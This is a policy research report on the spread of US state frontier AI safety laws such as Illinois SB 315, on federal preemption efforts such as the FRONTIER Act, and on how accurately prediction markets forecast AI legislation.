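Including SB 315 and the two laws already signed, three of 16 bills (19%) became full frontier safety laws. That is somewhat lower than the one in four implied by Babwah Brennen's "handful" of 2026 bills. Counting states instead of bills avoids the duplicates. Of the nine states with bills besides California and New York, only Illinois enacted a full law.

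### How Illinois passed SB 315

Senator Don Harmon filed SB 315 in January 2025 to amend Illinois's Predatory Loan Prevention Act. It cleared a committee 11 to 0 that March and then stalled. In May 2026, a Senate amendment replaced its entire text with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Legislators probably used the old bill because it had already been through committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) shows that a separate bill with the same title went back to committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

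Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were still backing rival Illinois bills in April. OpenAI supported SB 3444, by Democratic Senator Bill Cunningham. According to PPC Land, the bill would have protected frontier developers from civil liability when their models contributed to catastrophes, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 in May, and Cunningham became one of that bill's sponsors.

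LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) dates the amendment containing the new text to May 11, the Senate's 52 to 5 vote to May 21 and the House's 110 to 0 vote to May 27. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, led the bill, and 11 Republicans joined as sponsors, including the party's leaders in both chambers. The five votes against it came from Republican senators. Governor Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

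Illinois added to the shared text, including on whistleblower protection. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it went beyond California by requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to the employee who made the report.

The yearly audit is the larger addition. The Illinois General Assembly's final text requires large developers to hire an independent auditor from January 1, 2028. The developer and auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied with its duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

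The audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, not whether the framework is adequate. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could pass the audit and still release something risky. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without established national standards.

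### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Lehane calls OpenAI's approach "reverse federalism". With Congress deadlocked, the company asks large states to pass matching laws until they amount to a national standard. He told Politico that he modeled the plan on state privacy laws, where technology industry lobbyists got many states to pass nearly identical texts.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, Lehane (2026) listed the elements he wanted other states to adopt: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to the federal government.

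Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which has fought OpenAI over several of these laws, told Politico that he would have expected the company to ask Illinois for a law without audits. He saw OpenAI's endorsement as a "deliberate reset". He also said OpenAI had worked to weaken the California and New York laws, so its support for audits may not last if other states propose stricter ones.

States that copied privacy laws tended to drop the provision companies feared most. OpenAI's position makes this pattern a weaker guide to AI laws, because the next state has less reason to drop audits if the largest developers accept them. An audit requirement like Illinois's is therefore more likely to survive than the New York and California histories suggest. Limits on computing or on the release of models go beyond Lehane's list, so their odds have not improved.

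### Is Connecticut's law a copy?

Connecticut enacted SB 5 in 2026, after AI bills had failed in each of the two previous years. LexBlog reports that the state Senate passed bills in both years, but the House did not take them up after the governor threatened a veto. SB 5 copied only the whistleblower rule from the California and New York model. It imposes no duty to assess risks, report critical incidents or hire auditors.

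This can fairly be called a copy of one provision, but not of the whole law. It is also evidence that parts of a frontier law can pass inside a broader bill in a state that has not passed the full law.

### Other countries

No other country has clearly borrowed the American text. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks in state and international rules, but similar rules can come from a common source. The EU's AI Act became law more than a year before SB 53, so the EU could not have taken the Act's basic duties from California.

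### Whether the remaining states need to copy

Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a national compliance standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models there and everywhere else. Legislators in Illinois estimated that the three states hold about 40% of the American AI market but only about 20% of the population. If they are right, the rules could cover every large developer even if no other state adopts them. That fits the weak incentive to copy noted in the comparison with privacy laws, and may be why most sponsors added something to the shared text.

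States still have reasons to copy. A state law binds companies only as long as the state keeps it, and only that state's officials can enforce it, so a copy lets a second attorney general act if California's does not. Legislators also get political credit for passing a law, whether or not it changes what companies do. OpenAI wants more states to mirror the three, which removes much of the usual opposition to a plain copy.

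There has been only one near-exact copy, and it was still pending in July, so there isn't enough evidence yet to tell which of these views is right. Frontier safety rules could spread among companies without spreading among state legislatures, so a forecast question should at least specify which outcome it covers.

### The adoption rate so far

The lottery study's method gives a simple estimate of the yearly adoption rate for frontier laws. In 2025, the year of the first adoption, two of the 50 states adopted one. In 2026, one of the remaining 48 did. That makes three adoptions in 98 state-years, or 3.1% a year. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6% to 8.7%. If Connecticut counts as an adopter, the rate is 4.1%, with an interval from 1.1% to 10.1%.

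The 3.1% rate is close to the rate for lotteries, which took 22 years to reach 27 states. It is below DellaVigna and Kim's 5% for recent laws, but the interval easily includes both rates.

If each of the remaining 47 states had a 3.1% chance of adopting in 2027, the chance that at least one would adopt is about 77%. That chance would be 26% at the low end of the interval and 99% at the high end. The chance of reaching ten states by the end of 2030 would be about one in three, roughly half the estimate based on the privacy laws.

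These figures treat every state alike, but all three adoptions came from the 29 state-years in which Democrats controlled the whole state government, a rate of about 10%. The other 69 state-years had none. Zero in 69 is still consistent with a true rate as high as 5%, so the data do not rule out adoption by a Republican-led state.

The 2027 sessions will add 47 state-years, increasing the total by nearly half. If no state adopts a frontier law in those sessions, the adoption rate will fall to 2.1%, with an upper limit of about 6%. If four states adopt one, the rate will rise to 4.8%.

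## The congressional record: whether federal law will displace state laws

Any forecast of how far frontier AI laws will spread assumes that states stay free to pass them. Valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also pass a statute that bars states from regulating a subject altogether. Some members have tried to bar state AI regulation since May 2025, so far without success.

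Whether a federal bill would set a ceiling or a floor for state laws is a separate question from how strict its duties would be, because a ceiling can be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaces.

| Attempt | Date | Effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the budget bill | May–July 2025 | Ceiling for ten years, later five, with no federal safety duties | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
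| Defense bill | November–December 2025 | Ceiling, no agreed text | Leaders left it out |
| Executive order | December 11, 2025 | Lawsuits and funding conditions | In force |
| Great American AI Act, draft | June 2026 | Ceiling for three years | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | Ceiling on three subjects, no expiry date | In committee in September |
| Senate draft | September 2026 | Would override state AI laws | No text published by mid-September |
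| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | Would override some state laws | Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause |
| Trahan's proposal | November 2026 | Floor | Proposal only |
| SAFE AI Act | November 2026 | Floor | Outline only |

### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt, part of the budget bill that the House passed by a single vote in May 2025, would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions. Republican leaders chose that bill because the Senate can pass this kind of budget bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. Everything in such a bill must concern the budget, so the Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money.

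Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts how the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws was cut to five years before the Senate removed it. The 99 to 1 vote understates support for the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated the five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, and when she abandoned it the night before the vote, it lost its last chance of a majority. Cruz and other supporters then voted to remove it too.

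Preemption returned sooner than one would have expected from the vote. By November, House leaders were trying to add it to the annual defense bill, with President Trump's public support, but they gave up in early December. Congress has renewed the embryo-editing ban every year by attaching it to must-pass bills. That rider has few determined opponents, whereas Republican governors and attorneys general had joined Democrats in opposing the AI moratorium.

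### The executive order and the lawsuits

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so he used indirect pressure. He directed the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also requested a legislative proposal for Congress, and the White House published a framework in March 2026.

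On April 9, xAI sued Colorado over its law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department moved to join the suit later that month, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. This was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that the department did not answer when asked whether the case was part of the task force's work.

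Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI while the court considered the company's request to block it (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). The legislature repealed the law in May. The lawsuit may have sped up the repeal, but it can't have started it, because in March the governor's working group had unanimously proposed replacing the law. In July, a federal proposal aimed at state AI laws still singled out the Colorado statute (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

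In August the department took a smaller step in Minnesota, where xAI was challenging a ban on software that makes fake nude images of people. The department filed a "statement of interest", which gives a court the government's opinion without making the government a party to the case (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026)).

Neither case helps much in predicting how the frontier laws would fare in court. The equal protection argument against Colorado doesn't obviously apply to SB 53, which contains nothing about race or sex. The department would have to argue instead that a state law unduly burdens interstate commerce or that compulsory safety disclosures violate free speech. The Supreme Court made the commerce argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from other states. The free speech argument is the more serious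 threat, because in 2024 a federal appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required it to report how it moderated content.

The department's attention may also be shifting. In November it created another task force, this one to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*).

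### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026. It would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but still let them regulate how people use and deploy AI. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them.

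The draft offered similar federal duties in place of the state laws, plus audits every six months by licensed outside organizations. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that these duties would also have expired after three years.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It had three sponsors from each party and went to two House committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Its preemption clause covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause is aimed at.

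The narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was more critical. The new clause covers fewer subjects than the old one, but it is arguably worse for the three state laws because it is permanent, while the old one would have expired after three years.

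In other respects the FRONTIER Act is stricter than the laws it would replace.

| | The three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a framework | Companies with over $500 million in revenue in a year | Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years |
| Limits on release | None | The Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
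| Outside audits | Illinois only, from 2028 | Yearly, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day, and $10 million per day for defying a suspension |
| Is loss of control a reportable incident? | Only if it causes death or injury | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | None |

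A suspension would last up to 45 days at first. The Secretary could extend it only by issuing a final order with written findings, and that order would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. A company could argue that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face falls outside the incident definition in New York's final text, but that argument would be much harder to make under the federal bill.

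The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves several questions about preemption open. It bars states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subject areas. California could argue that duties dating from 2025 are not new. The sponsors clearly intend the bar to cover those duties, and a court might have to decide.

Whistleblower protection is not among the three subjects, so California's and Connecticut's rules would probably remain in force. New York's proposed power to limit a developer's computing is not clearly among them either. The bill could therefore displace what the states have enacted while still allowing measures that legislators have usually dropped.

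Companies would have at least a year after enactment to publish a federal framework, but the preemption clause has no delayed start date. That might leave no government able to enforce a framework requirement in the meantime. Congress left a much longer gap of this kind when it displaced Vermont's food-labeling law.

### The Senate draft, Anthropic's bill and the November proposals

In September, Reuters reported that John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating a Senate bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers to design their most advanced models with the goal of preventing catastrophes, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026) summarized the report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* and identified control of the safety tests as the main dispute. The senators had published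 no text, so outsiders could not tell whether the bill would override three statutes or hundreds.

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, outside evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to change.

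The direction changed on November 19, when Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and give the government emergency authority over dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy said it left room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Beyer said the legislative text was still to come.

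Trahan also proposed in November to let stronger state laws stand. Her change of position is better evidence than the outline, because over the summer she had sponsored a measure that would have overridden such laws.

Even a federal floor could displace part of a state law, because Illinois accepts compliance with an equivalent federal regime that includes independent audits in place of compliance with its own Act. Maloy says the SAFE AI Act would have outsiders check companies' work. If Illinois officials judged those checks equivalent, companies could follow the federal rules instead of the corresponding Illinois ones, even though Congress had preempted nothing. Anyone writing a forecast question about displacement should specify whether this counts.

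### One national rule or many state ones

Supporters of a ceiling want to prevent what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, calls a "patchwork" of state rules. A developer sells the same model in every state, so the strictest state effectively sets the rule for all of them, and voters elsewhere have no say in it. The federal government is also better able to test for some dangers, such as a model's ability to help with nuclear weapons, because the relevant information is classified.

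The complaint that state laws form a patchwork is a weak argument against today's frontier laws, because the three statutes share most of their text. It will become stronger when the Illinois audits begin, and much stronger if New York enacts limits on computing. The case for federal testing is better, but federal testing doesn't require a ceiling on state laws. The SAFE AI Act would combine federal emergency powers with state laws.

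Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft turned a floor into "a federal ceiling" and would stop states from responding to new harms. He called state legislators a "backstop" for when Congress stalls. The record of federal privacy bills supports him. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts, a test that is easier to apply to a particular bill.

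The 2025 moratorium failed that test because it imposed no federal safety duties. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to meeting it. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critique on the forum GreaterWrong, objects that the Act drops the June draft's whistleblower protections. It also calls displacing named state laws a "bold bet" when the federal version might not survive review.

The federal rule might not keep up with the technology. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less than 10^26 operations, the department could not bring those models under the law. States might not be able to regulate them either, because the clause protects anyone who builds an AI model, though states could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk only in terms of frontier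 models. New York's legislators proposed fixes for the gaps in the RAISE Act about three months after the July incident. A permanent federal ceiling on state rules would make some of those fixes depend on Congress.

Enforcement is the other worry, because most of the federal duties would depend on the Commerce and Justice departments, though state attorneys general could also sue. In September, Attorney General Todd Blanche said of new AI laws, "We don't need it" (Charles, *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, 2026). Five days earlier, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general had urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026).

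### How often Congress overrides state technology laws

The federal spam law of 2003 is the clearest example of what industry hopes for. Nevada had passed the first state law on unsolicited email in 1997, and more than 30 states followed. In September 2003 California passed a stricter law than most, which required senders to get permission first and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2004.

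Congress acted within weeks. The Senate passed the CAN-SPAM Act 97 to 0 in October, the House passed it 392 to 5 in November, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 16. The law let companies send unsolicited email until the recipient objected, and it gave recipients no right to sue. It overrode state spam rules except those against false or deceptive messages. Congress could have passed such a bill years earlier, but one strict state law with a fixed start date gave companies a reason to push for it quickly.

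The next table adds ten other subjects on which states acted before Congress settled the matter. Times run from the first notable state law.

| Subject | First state law | Federal override | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | California, 1960 | 1967, with an exception for California | 7 |
| Energy use of appliances | California, 1974 | 1987 | 13 |
| Taxes on internet access | Several states, about 1995 | 1998 | about 3 |
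| Electronic signatures | Utah, 1995 | 2000, unless a state adopts a uniform text | 5 |
| Spam | Nevada, 1997 | 2003 | 6 |
| Data breaches | California, 2002 | None | 24 so far |
| Spyware | Utah, 2004 | None | 22 so far |
| Biometric data | Illinois, 2008 | None | 18 so far |
| Self-driving cars | Nevada, 2011 | None by the end of 2025 | 14 |
| Labels on genetically engineered food | Vermont, 2014 | 2016 | 2 |
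| Consumer privacy | California, 2018 | None | 8 so far |

Congress overrode state law on six of the 11 subjects, and the median time to an override was five and a half years. It acted within three years on only two of the 11 (18%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 52%). For frontier laws, the three-year mark would be September 2028. One of the two early overrides, on food labeling, is debatable because Alaska required labels on engineered fish in 2005. Counting from that law would lengthen the time to that override to 11 years and leave only one override within three years.

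A yearly rate uses the information better because it counts the years without an override. The 11 subjects were exposed to a possible override for about 122 years in total, and six overrides in that time is 4.9% a year. But Congress overrode state law on all five subjects that states first regulated before 2000, and on only one of the six since. The newer group alone gives a rate of about 1% a year.

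Some of that contrast arises because the cases are hand-picked, and old state laws that Congress ignored are easy to forget. The rest is probably real, since Congress tried hard to settle several of the newer subjects. The House passed spyware bills by wide margins in 2004, 2005 and 2007, but the Senate never voted on any of them. So the number of current AI bills is weaker evidence that Congress will override state laws than it seems.

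Five of the six overrides came with a federal rule to replace the state ones. The exception is the ban on internet access taxes, which only barred states from imposing them. The appliance law is the most encouraging precedent for a bargain like the FRONTIER Act. Manufacturers facing different state standards accepted national ones in exchange for preemption, and Ronald Reagan signed the law in 1987 after rejecting an earlier version.

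That ban also shows how a temporary limit on state law can become permanent. Congress first imposed it for three years, extended it repeatedly, and made it permanent in 2016. A 1996 law on credit reporting also overrode several kinds of state rules until January 2004, and Congress removed the deadline a month before it arrived. If a future bill revives the three-year limit from the June draft, the states may not get their powers back when it expires.

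### What the November elections change

Democrats are due to control both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the election result could bring a federal standard.

The FRONTIER Act will expire with every other pending bill when the current Congress ends on January 3, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Until then, Congress could still add preemption to the defense bill, as it could a year ago. Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. The chair normally goes to the majority party's most senior member on the committee, and in 2025 the senior Democrat was Maria Cantwell, who fought the moratorium.

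The elections make a bare moratorium on state AI laws very unlikely, because Democratic leaders would decide which bills get a vote. The elections do much less to help pass a federal minimum standard that lets stronger state laws stand. Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto such a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Most bills will also still need 60 votes in the Senate.

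Divided government does not rule out an override. Four of the six overrides in the table became law when the president's party controlled neither chamber: appliances in 1987, internet taxes in 1998, electronic signatures in 2000 and food labels in 2016. Democrats have sponsored preemption before, and three of the six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are Democrats. The new majority gains a better bargaining position, because it can refuse any ceiling that doesn't come with duties at least as strict as the ones the states already have.

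Trahan will be the member to watch. If she and Obernolte reintroduce their bill together in early 2027, its section on state laws will show whether her November position was her new minimum or a starting point for negotiation.

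## Track records: how well people, markets and AI models have forecast AI policy

People made numerical forecasts about several AI laws before the outcomes were known, so there is now a small record to check. The record is mixed, and it covers so few separate events that luck could account for most of it.

The numbers come from two kinds of website. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. A contract that pays one dollar and trades at 23 cents implies a 23% chance. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold mostly uses a play currency called mana. On forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these into one crowd forecast.

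### SB 1047: four prices, one decision

On September 20, 2024, nine days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the Manifold market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the probability of a veto at 77%, of a signature at 17% and of the bill becoming law without a signature at 6%. The veto forecast had a Brier score of 0.05, better than the 0.72 from forecasting with Newsom's usual veto rate of about 15%.

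The market's score depends on when one reads the price. *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto SB1047?*, the online debate over the 15% rate, was about a price near 50%, which would have scored 0.25. Final prices are not useful either, because Polymarket kept its SB 1047 market open after the veto in case legislators overrode it. Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, lists the last ones at 99.8 or 99.9 cents for "no". A fair comparison has to use the price at a time chosen in advance, such as 30 days before the governor's deadline.

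Manifold had three other markets on the same event that day. One gave a 75% chance of a veto, one gave a 26% chance of the bill becoming law, and a copy of a Metaculus question put that chance at 23%. All four prices scored between 0.05 and 0.07. They shouldn't be counted as four separate successes, because they all forecast the same decision by Newsom and traders could see all four prices while they bet.

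The forecasting questions had slightly different criteria. According to Manifold's summary, the Metaculus question required the governor to sign the bill, but a California bill also becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it. The three-way market gave that outcome a 6% chance. If it had happened, SB 1047 would have become law, but the literal answer to the Metaculus question would have been no. Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?* accepted any route to becoming law, if the final bill was "substantively similar".

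After the veto, one trader predicted in a comment on that market that "the people with real power" would get their veto again when the next bill came around. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The trader gave no probability, so the wrong prediction never counted against their record.

### The state bills of 2025

The table shows Manifold's prices for the two frontier laws of 2025. The dates are approximate.

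| Question | Date of price | Chance of "yes" | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will California pass an AI safety bill in 2025? | January 2025 | 51% | Yes | 0.24 |
| Same | June 2025 | 47% | Yes | 0.28 |
| Will the RAISE Act be law on January 1, 2026? | August 2025 | 63% | Yes | 0.14 |
| Same | Mid-December 2025 | 43% | Yes | 0.32 |
| Will Hochul sign the RAISE Act by December 31, 2025? | August 2025 | 59% | Yes | 0.17 |
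| Same | October 2025 | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Same | Mid-December 2025 | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |

The California prices were about as accurate as a coin flip. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* never named SB 53, and its rules were inconsistent. One rule counted any law focused on "AI safety or AI regulation", which California was almost certain to pass, having already enacted a law on AI training data. Another required the bill to be primarily about AI safety. A price near 50% makes sense only if traders used the narrower rule.

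The Manifold market had only 10 traders and 1,097 mana of total volume in January, and 12 traders and 1,207 mana in June. Its price fell four points over those five months on about 110 mana of bets, so the 47% is closer to two people's opinion than to a market forecast. SB 53 also did not yet include its safety-framework duty in June.

The same June page listed a New York market, *Will there be a NY State AI Safety bill in 2025?*, at 24%. Manifold later had it at 63%. The title doesn't make clear whether a bill had to become law or only exist. If it had to become law, the June price scored 0.58, the worst of any here.

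#### The RAISE Act and a change of rules

Market prices usually become more accurate as a decision approaches, but prices on the RAISE Act became less accurate, mainly because of a dispute about what would count in settling the market.

Under the original rules of Manifold's *Status of the RAISE Act in New York on January 1, 2026*, a watered-down bill would still count unless the changes made it "a fundamentally different bill". On December 11, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Hochul had crossed out the legislature's text and substituted wording close to SB 53. The same day, the market's creator announced that a near-verbatim copy of SB 53 would not count as the RAISE Act becoming law. The market's probability for "has become law" was 63% in August and 43% in the days after the announcement.

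That 43% combined the chance that Hochul would sign with the chance that the market's creator would accept what she signed. If traders thought a signature was 85% likely, about the usual rate for a New York bill, the price implies only an even chance that it would count (0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 0.43). A forecaster who read the 43% as the chance of a signature alone would then have badly underestimated how likely traders thought she was to sign.

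Manifold's *New York State RAISE Act becomes law?* asked only whether Hochul would sign by December 31 and had no rule about rewritten bills. Its price fell from 60% in October to 49% in mid-December. At least one trader had sold without any news, as part of marking down quiet markets because the year was nearly over. Another trader replied that Hochul would probably decide around Christmas, and she signed on December 19.

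The creator of the status market had been trading in it, and sold their position after the signing to have no stake in the ruling. The final text was due in January. The creator then gave the original bill, the final version and the rules to two language models, Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, and planned to poll colleagues if the models disagreed. Both answered that the final version was still the same bill, and the market paid out on January 9.

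A simpler argument led to the same answer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that the agreed revisions were not yet law, so the June text was still the statute on January 1, the date in the question.

The market's rules included an earlier, harder case from Texas as an example. In June 2025, Manifold's traders gave "Texas HB 1709 / TRAIGA" a 3% chance of becoming law that year. Texas enacted a law called TRAIGA that month, but it had a different bill number and very different contents. The 3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.001 if the question was about the bill and 0.94 if it was about the name.

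#### Forecasts without numbers

Some of the better forecasts about these bills gave no probability. Before Newsom acted on SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said it was more likely to be signed than SB 1047 had been. MultiState (2025) had predicted that a signature in California would give Hochul political cover to sign in New York. Both were right about the direction. But "more likely than SB 1047" could mean any probability from about 25% to 99%, so scoring can't distinguish a confident forecast in that range from a cautious one.

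MultiState's prediction also implies that the two decisions were linked. If the signing of California's bill made the signing of New York's more likely, a correct forecast for California would also have helped in forecasting New York.

### Four questions about one moratorium

In 2025 forecasters on three sites gave probabilities for the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation. Each site defined the ban differently.

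| Question | What counted as "yes" | Would the five-year compromise have counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, preemption by July 14 | The House's ten-year provision becomes law | Unclear |
| Manifold, ten-year moratorium | A ten-year ban, or a penalty so heavy that it works as one | Probably not |
| Metaculus | A moratorium of five years or more in the signed act | Probably |
| Good Judgment Open | The Senate passes a moratorium of any length, including one tied to federal funds | Yes |

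The Senate removed the provision, so all four questions resolved "no". If the five-year compromise had survived, they would have resolved differently on different sites. One creator anticipated this and kept adding rules. In Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?*, a penalty of $500 million per state would not have counted as a ban, while one of $40 billion per state might have.

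The final forecasts were accurate, but they are little evidence of forecasting skill. The ten-year market ended near 1%, the crowd at Good Judgment Open (2025) at 3%, and the Metaculus (2025) question at 0.1%. The Metaculus question opened on June 30, the day before the Senate vote, and the site set July 4 as the scoring date. By then anyone who had read the news could get an almost perfect score.

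Traders also reached the right answer for reasons that turned out to be wrong. On Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?*, one argued that supporters would have to overrule the Senate parliamentarian on budget rules and in effect end the filibuster. Another thought supporters were more likely to win over some Democrats, though that was unlikely too. The provision failed because Senator Blackburn, a Republican, changed her mind. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) lists her as a co-sponsor of the amendment that removed it. A forecaster who scored well here by trusting the budget rules would have had no warning when preemption returned that autumn in a defense bill, to which those rules don't apply.

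Questions on federal safety laws also make forecasters look more skilled than they are, because most federal bills fail. According to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*, a copy of a Polymarket page, that market drew about $129,000 in trading and resolved "no". It did so even though a single clause anywhere in federal law that kept AI systems out of some application would have been enough for "yes". A forecaster who gave 5% to a question like this got a Brier score of 0.0025, where 0 is perfect, just for knowing that most bills fail.

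### How little three events can show

Only three of these events have a price from well before the outcome: SB 1047 at 23% to become law, the 2025 California law at 47%, and the RAISE Act at 63%. Their scores are 0.05, 0.28 and 0.14, and the average of 0.16 is better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

The margin of error is larger than the advantage. The three scores have a standard deviation of 0.115, which gives a standard error of 0.067 (0.115 divided by the square root of three). With only three observations, the 95% margin is 4.3 times the standard error, or about 0.29, so the true average could be anywhere from near zero to about 0.45.

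If Newsom had signed SB 1047 and every price had been the same, the average would have been 0.34, much worse than a coin flip. Even a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would have scored between 0.14 and 0.42 on these three questions, depending on luck.

The comparison with base rates has the same weakness. On the two bills awaiting a governor's decision, the market's Brier score averaged 0.09, compared with 0.37 for a forecast based only on each governor's usual veto rate (15% for Newsom and 14% for Hochul). The market's advantage came entirely from SB 1047. On the RAISE Act, the veto-rate forecast scored 0.02 and beat the market's 0.14, because traders had allowed for industry opposition, which changed the bill's text but did not lead to a veto.

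More questions would help only if they were about different things. A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that a correlated set is worth:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between their results. The four SB 1047 markets had a correlation of almost 1, so they counted as 4 / (1 + 3) = 1 question. AI laws in different states are less closely linked, but they share lobbyists, drafts, news events and the threat of federal preemption. Even with a correlation of 0.2, sixty questions would count as about five.

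A test of forecasting skill needs about 60 independent questions to show that an average score of 0.20 is better than 0.25 (lower is better), if scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical. States have enacted three frontier AI laws in two years. Anyone who wants to measure skill at forecasting AI law soon will therefore have to include chatbot, deepfake and employment bills, and skill at forecasting those may not carry over to frontier laws.

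### Metaculus's record on AI questions

Larger samples exist for AI questions in general. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, 2023) covers every AI question on the site that already had an answer. There were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and 88 questions that asked for a number or a date.

Metaculus combines forecasts in two ways. The Community Prediction is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records, then moves the result toward 0 or 100% because crowds tend to be too cautious. On the yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction 0.182.

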